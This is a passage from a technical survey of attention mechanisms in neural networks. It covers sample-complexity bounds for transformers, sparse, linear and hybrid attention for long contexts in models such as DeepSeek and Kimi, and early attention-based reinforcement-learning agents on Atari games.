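The pixel at the right shift scores 0, and its four nearest neighbors score −α. With α = 1, softmax gives the right pixel a weight of only about 0.32, but with α = 10 the weight is 0.9998. The head then copies that pixel's vector, and the head's value table acts as one entry in the filter. An exact match would require an infinite α, but a moderate value is enough in rounded computer arithmetic.

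A self-attention layer with enough heads can compute every function a convolutional layer can, and many others. Cordonnier and colleagues also trained six-layer networks on CIFAR-10 to see whether the extra freedom helped.

| Network | Test accuracy | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with 18 layers | 93.8% | 11.2 million |
| Attention by position, bell-curve windows | 93.8% | 12.1 million |
| Attention by position, learned encodings | 91.8% | 12.3 million |
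| Attention by position and content | 87.1% | 29.5 million |

The most flexible version did worst. Cordonnier and colleagues thought it was harder to train, probably because of its additional weights. In the version with bell-curve windows, training spread the nine heads in each layer into a grid around the current pixel, much like a convolutional filter, and so moved the network toward the more restricted design.

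### Counting functions

*Foundations of Attention Mechanisms in Deep Neural Network Architectures*, a 2022 conference submission, counts the functions that very simple networks can compute. These networks are built from threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough and 0 otherwise. With n inputs that are each 0 or 1, a threshold unit can compute about 2^(n²) different functions. In a basic form of attention, a second unit with the same inputs multiplies the first unit's output and can switch it off. The pair can compute about 2^(2n²) functions.

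The multiplication therefore enlarges the hypothesis space. With 100 inputs, the base-2 logarithm of its size rises from about 10,000 to about 20,000. The number of weights doubles as well, so each weight adds about as much to the logarithm as before. By the bound for finite hypothesis spaces, the number of examples guaranteed to be enough also doubles.

A transformer's weights can vary continuously, which gives infinitely many functions. To count them anyway, theorists group functions whose outputs agree to within a tolerance ε. For a given set of m inputs, the *covering number* is the smallest number of representative functions such that every function in the hypothesis space stays within ε of one of them on all m inputs. For example, infinitely many functions multiply a number between 0 and 1 by a weight between 0 and 1, but with a tolerance of 0.05, ten representatives with weights 0.05,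 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 are enough. The logarithm of the covering number replaces log|H| in the guarantee.

### A logarithmic dependence on context length

Edelman, Goel, Kakade and Zhang bounded the covering number of transformers in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. They assume limits on the size of the weight tables and of each token's vector, and these limits do not depend on the length of the text. Without a limit on the weight in the example above, no finite set of representatives would be enough.

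The central step is to show that a small change in an attention head's parameters has a small effect on its output, however many tokens the input contains. Suppose the change shifts every score by at most 0.01. Each exponential in the softmax then changes by at most about 1%, and so does the sum it is divided by, so each attention weight changes by at most about 2% of its value. Because the attention weights add up to one, their total change is at most about 0.02 for any number of tokens.

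More generally, the absolute values of the derivatives of all the attention weights α with respect to all the scores add up to 2(1 − Σₜ αₜ²), which is never more than 2. Errors in the value vectors do not accumulate either, since a weighted average of errors cannot exceed the largest one. The effect on the output therefore depends on the largest error at any position, not on their sum. By contrast, in a linear layer with a separate weight for each position, 10,000 errors of 0.01 could add up to 100.

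The next step relies on weight sharing. The same tables compute the scores and values of all T tokens in each of the m inputs, so the representatives have to be accurate on mT token vectors. For linear functions with bounded weights, the logarithm of the covering number grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. For one head, this gives a bound of the form

log(covering number) ≤ (B d² / ε²) · log(mT)

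where d is the length of a token's vector and B depends on the size limits.

The number of examples needed for the guarantee therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the context length. When the context grows from 100 tokens to 10,000, its natural logarithm doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while a linear dependence would multiply the requirement by 100. The actual increase is less than double because the logarithm also includes the number of examples, m. With 1,000 examples, log(mT) rises from 11.5 to 16.1, or by 40%.

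This bound is the strongest formal support for the idea that attention restricts the hypothesis space. But its proof uses only the facts that the network shares weights across tokens and that attention weights add up to one. A network that averaged all the tokens equally would satisfy a similar bound, so the restriction does not come from selecting the right tokens.

The bound holds for fixed position encodings, such as the sines and cosines of the original transformer. If the network learns a separate vector for each position, as the Vision Transformer does, the dependence on context length could become linear.

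### Finding a few relevant inputs

A small hypothesis space is useful only if it contains the functions people want. Edelman and colleagues showed that transformers with bounded weights can compute functions of T binary inputs that depend on only s of them. The attention layer gives nearly equal weight to the s relevant positions, and the feedforward network computes the function from the result. An arbitrary function of s binary inputs has 2^s cases, which is 8 for three inputs and about a million for twenty, so the guarantee is most useful when very few inputs matter.

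Edelman and colleagues' main experiment used strings of T random bits. The label was 1 if three particular bits were all 1 and 0 otherwise, and a transformer had to learn from examples which three they were. For 400 bits there are about 10.6 million possible triples. Each label provides at most one bit of information, so a learner with no prior knowledge of the positions needs at least 24 examples. In the training runs they show for this length, the transformer overfitted with 100 examples and found the rule with 200.

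The number of examples needed grew more slowly than the length of the string. This agrees with the theory, although sublinear growth is a weaker finding than logarithmic growth. The task also did not require attention to depend on the input, because the three positions were the same in every example. A single threshold unit can compute the same function by checking whether the three bits add up to 3.

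In a second experiment, the label recorded whether the number of ones among three hidden bits was odd or even. This function, called a parity, is much harder to learn by gradient descent because knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict the label, so partial progress doesn't reduce the error. Theory suggests that gradient descent needs on the order of T^s steps to learn a parity of s hidden bits among T, or 8,000 for three among 20.

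The transformer learned three-bit parities in strings of 10, 15 and 20 bits. Its accuracy stayed at chance for a long time, then abruptly became perfect. With 20 bits there are only 1,140 possible triples, so 11 well-chosen examples could in principle identify the right one. The difficulty lies in searching for the triple, which a bound on the number of examples does not measure. Edelman and colleagues left open why gradient descent succeeds.

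### Proofs that other networks need more

Proving that other networks need more than attention does requires a lower bound for those networks as well as an upper bound for attention. Li and colleagues proved such a lower bound for fully connected networks when they compared them with convolutional ones.

A simpler example of theirs shows how such a proof works. Each input has d numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number, so adding up the d numbers gives the label. As in their main proof, rotating all the training and test inputs together leaves a fully connected network's predictions unchanged, so its prediction can depend on a new input only through that input's dot products with the training inputs. If the nonzero number is in a position where no training input had one, all these dot products are zero whatever its sign, and the network can only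 guess. After d/2 training examples, this is still true of at least half of the positions.

The rotation argument does not apply to adaptive training methods such as Adam, which adjust each weight's step size separately. For these methods, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap, in which a fully connected network needs a number of examples proportional to d while a convolutional one needs a constant number.

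The informative tasks for studying attention are those in which the relevant tokens change from one input to the next. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*. The input is T random vectors of d numbers each and a list of q positions, and the correct output is the average of the vectors at those positions.

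A fully connected network needs at least Td units in its first layer to compute this well. With fewer units, the input can change in some direction without affecting the first layer, but the correct output depends on every direction. For 200 vectors of five numbers and a list of three positions, the network needs 1,000 units. The proven minimum error for a network one unit short is only about 0.0017, compared with an error of 1.67 for a network that always outputs zeros. This minimum grows with each missing unit, so a network with 500 units must have an error of at least 0.8.

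A one-layer transformer needs a width on the order of only d + q log T, and Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds the solution. In the simplest version of the proof, each position has its own code and all the weights start at zero, so the tokens begin with equal attention weights. Training then raises the scores of the listed positions above the others by an amount C, which gives each listed position an attention weight of

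1 / (q + (T − q) e^(−C))

With T = 200 and q = 3, this weight is 0.005 at the start, 0.23 when C reaches 5 and 0.332 when C reaches 10. It approaches the ideal value of one third but never reaches it.

In their experiment, the transformer also handled sequences of 250 to 400 vectors after training on sequences of 200, but only if it was trained with new random position codes at every step. With fixed codes, the error on longer sequences never reached zero. The proof establishes a gap in network width, not in sample complexity, because it assumes unlimited training data. Wang and colleagues list a guarantee for limited data as an open question.

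*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (2025) addresses that question for a related task, in which each output depends on q of the N input tokens and the relevant tokens can differ from one output to another. A one-layer transformer with at least q heads can learn the task from a number of examples that is almost independent of N. A feedforward network of any size needs at least on the order of Nd examples, where d is the number of values in each token, or about 100,000 when N is 1,000 and d is 100. The number of examples a recurrent network needs grows as some power of N.

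The gap between transformers and recurrent networks becomes much smaller when all the outputs are the same, because the number of examples a recurrent network needs then grows only as a power of log N. Text classification resembles this easier task, while translation resembles the general one because each output word depends on different source words. The lower bound for recurrent networks also relies on a proof that they need large weights to represent the general task. Their disadvantage therefore comes partly from what they can represent, which fits the rival explanation that attention widened what networks could compute.

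### Weight sharing and selection

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) makes it possible to separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of selecting tokens. Each input has L tokens, and each token is a vector of d random numbers. Some inputs also contain a faint signal, a fixed vector of strength θ added to a few tokens at random positions. The network has to detect whether the signal is present.

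They compared three classifiers. The *flattened* classifier is a linear function with a separate weight for each of the Ld numbers in the input. The *pooled* classifier averages the tokens and applies a linear function with d weights to the average. The *attention* classifier does the same, except that it weights each token in the average by comparing it with a learned query vector.

If R of the L tokens contain a signal of strength θ, averaging reduces its strength to θR/L, while the noise in the same direction is about 1/√L. Their ratio is θR/√L, so for fixed R the signal has to grow with √L to remain detectable. The flattened classifier has the same limitation because the signal's position varies between inputs.

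Attention needs a signal only slightly stronger than √(2 log L), which is about the size of the largest of L random noise values. Such a signal stands out from the noise, so softmax can give its tokens nearly all the weight. As L grows from 100 to 10,000 tokens, √L rises from 10 to 100, while √(2 log L) rises only from 3.0 to 4.3. Replacing softmax with a function that treats each token separately removes the advantage, because the weights then no longer have a fixed total.

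These results assume the best possible weights. Barnfield and colleagues also calculated the test error after training on n examples, for large n and d. With a squared-error loss and almost no regularization, the errors are approximately

pooled: E + Δ · d/n

flattened: E + L · Δ · d/n

attention: E′ + Δ′ · d/n

E and E′ are the errors that remain with unlimited data, and Δ and Δ′ are constants. The flattened classifier has L times as many weights to learn as the pooled one, so it needs L times as many examples to come equally close to the same final error E. With 1,000 tokens, it needs 1,000 times as many.

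Neither of the classifiers in this comparison uses attention. The large saving in examples comes from sharing weights across tokens, as in the convolutional networks that Lahoti and colleagues analyzed. Attention also shares weights across tokens, and it adds selection, which lowers the final error from E to E′ when the query vector matches the signal well. Selection enlarges the hypothesis space, because the pooled classifier is the special case of attention in which the query vector is zero.

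A separate calculation by Barnfield and colleagues supports this. They estimated the largest number of random examples from this task that each classifier can fit perfectly. In the two-token case they show, the flattened classifier could fit the most examples, followed by attention and then the pooled classifier. Part of the derivation is heuristic, but the estimates agreed well with simulations.

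### How much the proofs explain

Real transformers may not satisfy the assumptions behind the logarithmic bound. Ordinary training sets no fixed limit on the size of the weights, and some useful solutions need large ones. In Cordonnier and colleagues' imitation of convolution, α must be large for a head to pick out a single pixel, and in the proof by Wang and colleagues, C keeps growing as training continues.

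The bound by Edelman and colleagues also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of layers if any weight matrix can lengthen the vectors it multiplies. If each layer contributed a factor of 2, a 24-layer network would need about 17 million times as many examples for the same guarantee.

The bound is also too loose to predict accuracy. Consider a single head with token vectors of 512 numbers, 1,000 tokens, and all the size limits equal to 1. If the unspecified constants are also 1, the bound requires about 6 billion examples to guarantee that the training and test losses differ by at most 0.1. The Vision Transformer, with at least 12 layers of several heads each, learned to classify most ImageNet photographs correctly from 1.3 million images. Edelman and colleagues aimed only for the best dependence on context length and expected that others could improve the rest of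 the bound. The bound is useful for showing how the required number of examples grows with context length, but even this growth is an upper limit, and a real network may need far fewer examples.

Training can matter more than the size of the hypothesis space. Barnfield and colleagues trained the query vector of their attention classifier with two steps of gradient descent, then fitted the remaining weights. Two steps were enough to align the query vector with the signal when data was plentiful and the learning rates were suitable. With too little data or poorly chosen learning rates, the vector aligned poorly or even pointed the opposite way. Attention could then do worse than both linear classifiers, even with unlimited data for the remaining weights. A query vector of zero would have matched the pooled classifier, so the hypothesis space contained a better function that training did not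 reach.

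## 2019 to 2026: Attending to less of a long text

The bounds in the previous section cover the number of training examples but not computation, which became the tighter limit as texts grew longer. The computation needed for full self-attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons per head in each layer, even with masking.

Generating text takes additional memory. A transformer uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens to produce each new one, so it stores them in the *KV cache* and loads them at every step. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports theoretical estimates that attention takes 70% to 80% of the time needed to generate a token when the context is 64,000 tokens long.

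### Fixed patterns

Child, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, reduced the number of comparisons for a text of n tokens from about n² to about n√n. As *LongNet* (2023) describes their pattern, the network divides the text into blocks, and each token attends to its own block and to the last token, or last few tokens, of each earlier block.

For 100,000 tokens, the best block length is about 316. Each token attends to at most about 630 others, and the whole text needs about 32 million comparisons per head, roughly 160 times fewer than with full attention. Information can still travel between any two tokens in two steps, because the last token of each block can attend to the rest of its block, and later tokens can attend to that last token. But a name 60,000 tokens earlier is available only through a vector that must also represent the other 315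 tokens in its block.

A fixed pattern also doesn't depend on what the text contains. *Efficient Content-Based Sparse Attention with Routing Transformers* (2020) introduced a network that selects tokens by the similarity of their content, without first computing every attention score. Its experiments also showed that purely local attention was a strong competitor once the network was large enough.

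### Linear attention

*Linear attention* replaces softmax with a simpler scoring function. A function φ turns each query and key into a list of positive numbers, and the weight of a token is proportional to the dot product of φ(q) and φ(k). For a query q, the context vector is then

φ(q) · Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) vⱼᵀ / (φ(q) · Σⱼ φ(kⱼ))

Neither sum involves the query, so the network can add each token to the two sums once and then discard it. If φ produces lists of 64 numbers and the values also have 64, one sum is a 64-by-64 table and the other is a list of 64. Together they take up 4,160 numbers per head, regardless of the length of the text. Full attention has to store 12.8 million numbers per head at 100,000 tokens.

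Linear attention is therefore a kind of recurrent network, as *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows formally. Many versions cannot concentrate their weight on one token as sharply as softmax can. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that this hurts performance on tasks that depend on picking out exact tokens, such as code completion, and that newer gated versions recover some of the sharpness.

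### Learned selection

Yuan and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, designed a network that learns which parts of the text to read closely. Each token combines the results of three kinds of attention:

1. A small network compresses each block of 32 tokens into one key and one value, with a new block starting every 16 tokens. The token attends to all these compressed blocks.
2. The weights from this first step rank larger blocks of 64 tokens. The token attends to every token in 16 of them, always including the first block of the text and the two most recent.
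3. The token attends to the 512 tokens just before it.

Picking 16 blocks is a hard choice, like the choice of a glimpse in 2014, so backpropagation cannot train it directly. Yuan and colleagues rank the blocks by soft attention weights instead of using random trials and rewards. These weights also contribute directly to the output, so backpropagation can train them, and training them changes which blocks are picked.

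They trained this network and a full-attention network of the same general design, each with 27 billion weights, on 270 billion tokens. LongBench is a collection of tests on long documents. The last row gives the share of competition mathematics problems answered correctly after further training on worked solutions.

| Test | Full attention | Native Sparse Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine general benchmarks | 0.443 | 0.456 |
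| LongBench average | 0.437 | 0.469 |
| Competition mathematics, up to 16,384 tokens | 0.092 | 0.146 |

At 64,000 tokens, the sparse network computed attention 9 times faster in the forward pass and 6 times faster in the backward pass. Yuan and colleagues also estimate that it would write text 11.6 times faster at that length, based on the number of tokens loaded from memory.

Restricting the trained full-attention network to each query's highest-scoring tokens, about as many as the sparse network reads, lowered its LongBench score from 0.437 to 0.423. Training with the restriction therefore worked better than imposing it afterward.

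The sparse network also had a lower loss during pretraining. Yuan and colleagues suggest that sparsity filters out noise from irrelevant text, which would fit the idea that restriction helps learning. However, the sparse network is more than a restricted version of the other one. It has separate keys and values for each of the three kinds of attention and an additional network for compressing blocks, and these may account for the lower loss.

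### Selection in production

The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a different version, which DeepSeek put into a large commercial model. A small network, the *indexer*, scores every earlier token, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. It uses ordinary softmax within that set, so the design combines hard and soft attention.

The developers started from a finished full-attention model and trained the indexer in two stages. For the first 2.1 billion tokens, they froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to reproduce the distribution of the model's attention weights. They then switched on the selection and trained the whole model, including the indexer, for another 944 billion tokens. In this stage, the main model learned from its errors in predicting the next token, while the indexer still learned only to match the main model's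 attention weights.

In the second stage, the indexer gets a training signal only for the tokens it selects. If it misses a useful token, nothing directly corrects the mistake, just as a glimpse network learned nothing about places it did not visit. The first stage reduces this risk by starting the indexer with a good ranking of all the tokens.

Yuan and colleagues had tried a similar imitation method on blocks of tokens in a smaller network, but it gave a higher loss than their own design. The later version may have worked better because it started from a model whose attention weights were already worth imitating.

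The sparse model performed about as well as its full-attention predecessor on standard benchmarks and in blind comparisons by users. It scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents, though its additional training may explain this gain. Still, the sparse model attends to only 1 in 64 tokens per layer at the full context length of 128,000 tokens, so most of the tokens that full attention covered were unnecessary.

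Total computation still grows with the square of the text's length, because the indexer scores every earlier token for each token. According to *IndexCache* (2026), each indexer operation takes about a tenth of the computation of a main attention operation, but the indexer's total becomes significant for long texts. *IndexCache* proposes reusing one layer's selection in other layers.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that handles contexts of a million tokens and compresses the text before selecting from it. About half of its layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, score the entries and read the 1,024 with the highest scores. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. Every layer also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. The table shows what one token needs in one layer when 100,000 tokens precede it.

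| Design | Entries scored only to make the selection | Entries read by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | none | 100,000 |
| Sparse Transformer, blocks of 316 | none | at most about 630 |
| Native Sparse Attention | none | at most 7,784 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100,000 | 2,048 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lightly compressed layer | 25,000 | 1,152 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, heavily compressed layer | none | 909 |

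At a million tokens, the larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. The smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, uses about a third as many weights per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, yet scored 44.7 on a long-document benchmark against 40.2 for the older model. Its training data and training method also changed, so the higher score may not come from the new attention layers. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other versions of learned selection from MiniMax, Qwen and LongCat.

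### Running summaries

Other designs read each token once and keep a fixed-size summary, like the recurrent networks of 2014. *State-space models* update this summary with a mostly linear rule that can run in parallel during training. In Mamba, the best-known one, the current token determines how much of the old summary to keep.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings, whereas a model that keeps only a fixed-size summary cannot once the string is long enough. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a text of 100,000 tokens can take up to about 1.5 million bits to store. The 4,160 numbers in the linear attention head described above hold about 67,000 bits at 16 bits each, so a perfect copy would need at least 23 such heads, and large networks have many more.

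Training a model to use its capacity seems harder than providing it, as it was for the first neural translators. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear-attention models can learn substantial recall when trained on the recall task itself, but that ordinary language-model training does not reliably produce it.

Newer versions manage the summary more carefully. Plain linear attention adds every key and value to the same table, so two values with similar keys blend together. The *delta rule* first looks up what the table W already returns for the new key k, and then writes only the difference from the new value v:

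W_new = W + β (v − Wk) kᵀ

If k has length 1 and β is 1, looking up k in the new table returns v, so the new value replaces the old one. If β is 0.5, the lookup returns the midpoint between the old value and v. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole table a little at each step, so old entries fade. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Kimi Delta Attention can fade different parts of the table at different rates.

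### Hybrids

Most large models that use such summaries also keep some attention layers. *Jamba* (2024) reports that an early hybrid of Mamba and attention learned from examples in its input about as well as a transformer, while pure Mamba had difficulty doing so.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, report that their 48-billion-weight hybrid outperformed full attention on every task they tested when both had the same training. It needed up to 75% less cache and wrote text up to six times faster with a context of a million tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot scaled the design up to 2.8 trillion weights in Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar ratio in Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention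 layer.

### What disappears without attention

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested what the attention layers in hybrids do by switching them off. They hid a fact in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text and asked three hybrids for it. With all attention layers off while the models wrote their answers, all three scored zero, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question.

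Jamba needed only about 15% of its attention heads to find the fact almost every time. Keeping only those heads lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by six points, while removing all attention lowered it by about 42. On a set of simpler language tests, removing all attention lowered its score by only 6.6 points.

A narrower experiment in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) disabled nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B. The model's accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, but its accuracy on other knowledge questions stayed at 70%. The model still had the knowledge but had probably lost the ability to use the answer options in the prompt.

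*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, by erasing either the attention cache or the recurrent state after the models have read a text. With only the cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up a value in a small dictionary or an item in a list. With only the recurrent state, they scored zero, even on short lists.

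The reverse happened with an instruction to answer in a certain language. The recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of the models' accuracy, and the cache alone about 1%. With only the cache, the models could name the requested language but still answered in English.

When Afendulev and colleagues combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, the answer took its facts from the first and its language from the second at least 99% of the time. This split is therefore unlikely to be just a side effect of erasing part of the memory.

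The recurrent state retains some information about the words in a text. Given a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep", models with only the recurrent state tended to classify "sleep" as on the list, while models with only the cache correctly classified it as absent.

These experiments show where trained hybrids store exact details, but not whether recurrent layers could store them, because those layers may not learn recall if attention already provides it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) addresses this by comparing transformers with purely linear models. It concludes that linear layers learn recall far more slowly, and that models need attention to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back.

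According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), softmax attention does the retrieving in hybrid models, while the linear layers help determine what it looks for.

### Adding irrelevant text

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested how well attention ignores irrelevant text in five small models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. The model tested at the longest lengths was at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence as filler. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler consisted of sentences in the same form, with other codes and a noun drawn at random from a short list.

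At 32,000 tokens, about 50 of the added sentences gave the river a different code, and nothing marked the right one, so even a perfect reader could only have guessed. The low scores therefore do not show that attention failed to ignore irrelevant text. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens where no other sentence mentioned the river, accuracy was 97% to 100%, so these small models could ignore sentences that resembled the right one but concerned something else, at least in short texts.

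The softmax formula explains why unrelated text does so little damage. To receive 90% of the weight among 1,000 unrelated tokens with equal scores, the right token needs a score 9.1 higher than theirs. Among 100,000, the lead must be 13.7, so 100 times as much unrelated text raises the required lead by only 4.6.

Text on the same topic as the question is harder to ignore than unrelated text. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage that answered a question and many that did not. Some of the others were misleading passages found by a search on the question, and a language model had checked that they did not contain the answer. In one typical case, replacing the first 10% of unrelated passages with misleading ones caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

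Suppose the right passage has a score of 9 and 100 unrelated passages have a score of 1 each. The right passage receives 97% of the weight. If ten of the others score 8 instead, its share falls to 21%, and if all 100 do, it falls to 3%. The first few close competitors therefore cause most of the loss, and removing half of the 100 restores little of it.

Learned selection probably would not solve this problem. An indexer that imitates attention scores would drop the unrelated text, which does little harm anyway, and keep the misleading passages because they score highly. It would therefore mainly reduce computation rather than improve focus.

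Larger models can also be distracted by irrelevant text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that removing distracting documents improved the scores of four models by 2% to 8% by the end of a long series of edits, and that the benefit grew over the series. Shortening the input does not always help, since a cut can remove useful text along with the distractions. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared ordinary cuts with cuts that removed only irrelevant material, using GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. The two methods sometimes led to opposite conclusions about whether less context helps.

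### What long texts still require

Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, no longer has any full-attention layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the model, whose weights became public in November 2026, keeps the 69 delta-attention layers and replaces the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's method, in which each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones. Together with DeepSeek's own models, this shows that full attention is not essential, even in some of the largest open models.

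Some form of attention over stored tokens still appears to be essential. The indexer in K3.1 Pro can select any earlier token, so the model must keep an entry for each one. Some other hybrids combine linear layers with attention over a sliding window. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) tested this arrangement with windows of 2,048 tokens. A sliding window keeps memory use constant, but for text before the window the model has to rely on the linear layers' summary. The evidence on recall suggests that exact names and numbers from that text would often be lost, unless better training teaches linear layers to retain them.

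For long texts, these results support the explanation that attention widened what networks could compute more than the explanation that it narrowed their search. DeepSeek restricted how much each token reads and saved computation without a clear change in quality. Replacing attention with a fixed-size summary puts a stricter limit on what a network can represent, and models lose exact recall as a result, although slow learning accounts for part of that loss.

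## 2015 to 2020: Attention in reinforcement learning agents

Computation is the main limit on attention over long texts, but reinforcement learning is often limited more by experience, because an agent produces its own training data by acting. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers added attention to agents that played video games, partly hoping the agents would learn more from the same amount of play.

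### Why the search is harder

Chaudhry and Ren write that reinforcement learning is difficult because the agent must explore an unknown environment and work out which earlier actions earned a delayed reward, and because the number of possible states and actions can be enormous.

A supervised learner can score every function on the same examples, but one run of a game tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. Kearns, Mansour and Ng showed in 2000 how to reuse the data anyway. The agent acts at random, and the learner scores each policy on the runs that happen to match it. With A possible actions at each of T steps, a random run matches a given policy with probability 1/A^T. Finding a policy within ε of the best among N policies therefore takes a number of runs on the order of

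A^T · log N / ε²

With two actions and 20 steps, A^T is about a million. No method can avoid this factor without assumptions about the environment. Suppose 20 left-or-right turns lead to one of 1,048,576 rooms, and only one room contains a reward. Each run reveals the contents of one room and nothing about the others.

Shrinking the hypothesis space does little here, because the number of runs depends on N, the number of policies, only through its logarithm. Cutting a million policies to a thousand halves the number of runs, while cutting the 20 turns to 10 divides the number of runs by 1,024. The agent could instead test the policies one by one, but the number of runs would then grow in proportion to N, so this is practical only when N is small.

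Reducing the number of states is more promising. Kearns and Singh proved in 1998 that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of runs that grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. An agent that can safely treat many situations as the same therefore has much less to explore.

Irpan (2018) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, before its median score on 57 Atari games matched human level. Most people pick up one of these games within minutes. The original Deep Q-Network had not reached that level after 200 million frames.

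Irpan also describes a simulated two-legged robot that was rewarded for moving forward and learned to push itself along on its back. He guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that a flip earned slightly more. By then all its data came from flipping, and it never tried to run properly.

### What attention could narrow

Attention might narrow what an agent takes from its current observation, what it retrieves from memory, or which action sequences it tries. Researchers usually build attention to select or average inputs, so it applies to observations and memories.

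Ignoring irrelevant features can make learning faster. If a screen has 20 on-off features and only three matter, an agent that ignores the other 17 faces 8 situations instead of about a million. Whatever it learns in one situation applies to every screen with the same three values. But the agent has to discover which three features matter, and if it drops a relevant one, it can no longer tell apart situations that call for different actions.

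The same filter does not help the agent find the 20 turns that lead to the hidden reward. An agent that ignores the wallpaper and attends only to the corridor still has 1,048,576 routes to try. Hard attention can even enlarge the search, as in the 2014 Catch experiment, where the agent had to learn where to look as well as how to move.

### Attention and learning in people

In 2017, Leong, Radulescu, Niv and colleagues published *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, a study of how people filter what they learn from. Volunteers repeatedly chose among options that each combined a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these three dimensions affected the reward at any time, and the volunteers had to learn which by trial and error. Three faces, three landmarks and three tools make 27 combinations, but someone who attends only to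 the relevant dimension has three values to learn.

The researchers estimated each person's attention from eye movements and brain scans. Attention affected both the choices people made and what they learned from the results. In the model of this process, an option's value is the attention-weighted sum of the values of its three features. After a surprising reward, each feature's value changes in proportion to the attention it received. What people learned also changed where they attended next.

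In *Holistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Radulescu, Niv and the computer scientist Dana Ballard proposed that knowledge of how an environment is organized directs attention, which focuses trial-and-error learning on the relevant dimensions. This explains part of how people learn quickly, but it also means attention depends on knowledge that a newly initialized network lacks. The volunteers already recognized faces and tools, and people who see Irpan's robot already know that running works better than sliding on one's back.

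### A Q-network with attention

A *Deep Q-Network* (DQN) receives the last four frames of a game, estimates the total future reward of each available action, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A recurrent version, DRQN, receives one frame at a time and uses an LSTM as memory. *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) added attention to DRQN.

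In the Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network, a convolutional network turns each frame into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors with 256 numbers each. Soft attention, as in Xu and colleagues' captioner, gives the LSTM a weighted average of these 49 vectors. An LSTM with 256 units has about 0.5 million weights when its input is this average, but would have about 13 million if its input were all 49 vectors. The complete agent had 845,171 weights, about half as many as DQN.

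Sorokin and colleagues also built a hard-attention version, which they trained with REINFORCE. The table shows each agent's best average score in 5 million steps of training.

| Game | DQN | DRQN | Hard attention | Soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 20 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 3,005 | 7,263 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 558 | 650 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 128 | 197 |
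| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 2,510 | 5,356 |

The soft attention agent beat DRQN, the closest agent without attention, on four of the five games, although DRQN updated its weights four times as often. The attention agent learned much more from the same amount of play on Seaquest and Gopher, but it hardly learned at all on Breakout. Training the LSTM on longer stretches of play helped a little there, but DQN stayed ahead.

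Hard attention did worse than soft attention on every game except Breakout, even though it started from the soft version's trained convolutional weights. In Seaquest, the hard-attention agent never learned to surface the submarine for air. Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to its training method, which tends to settle on a poor solution.

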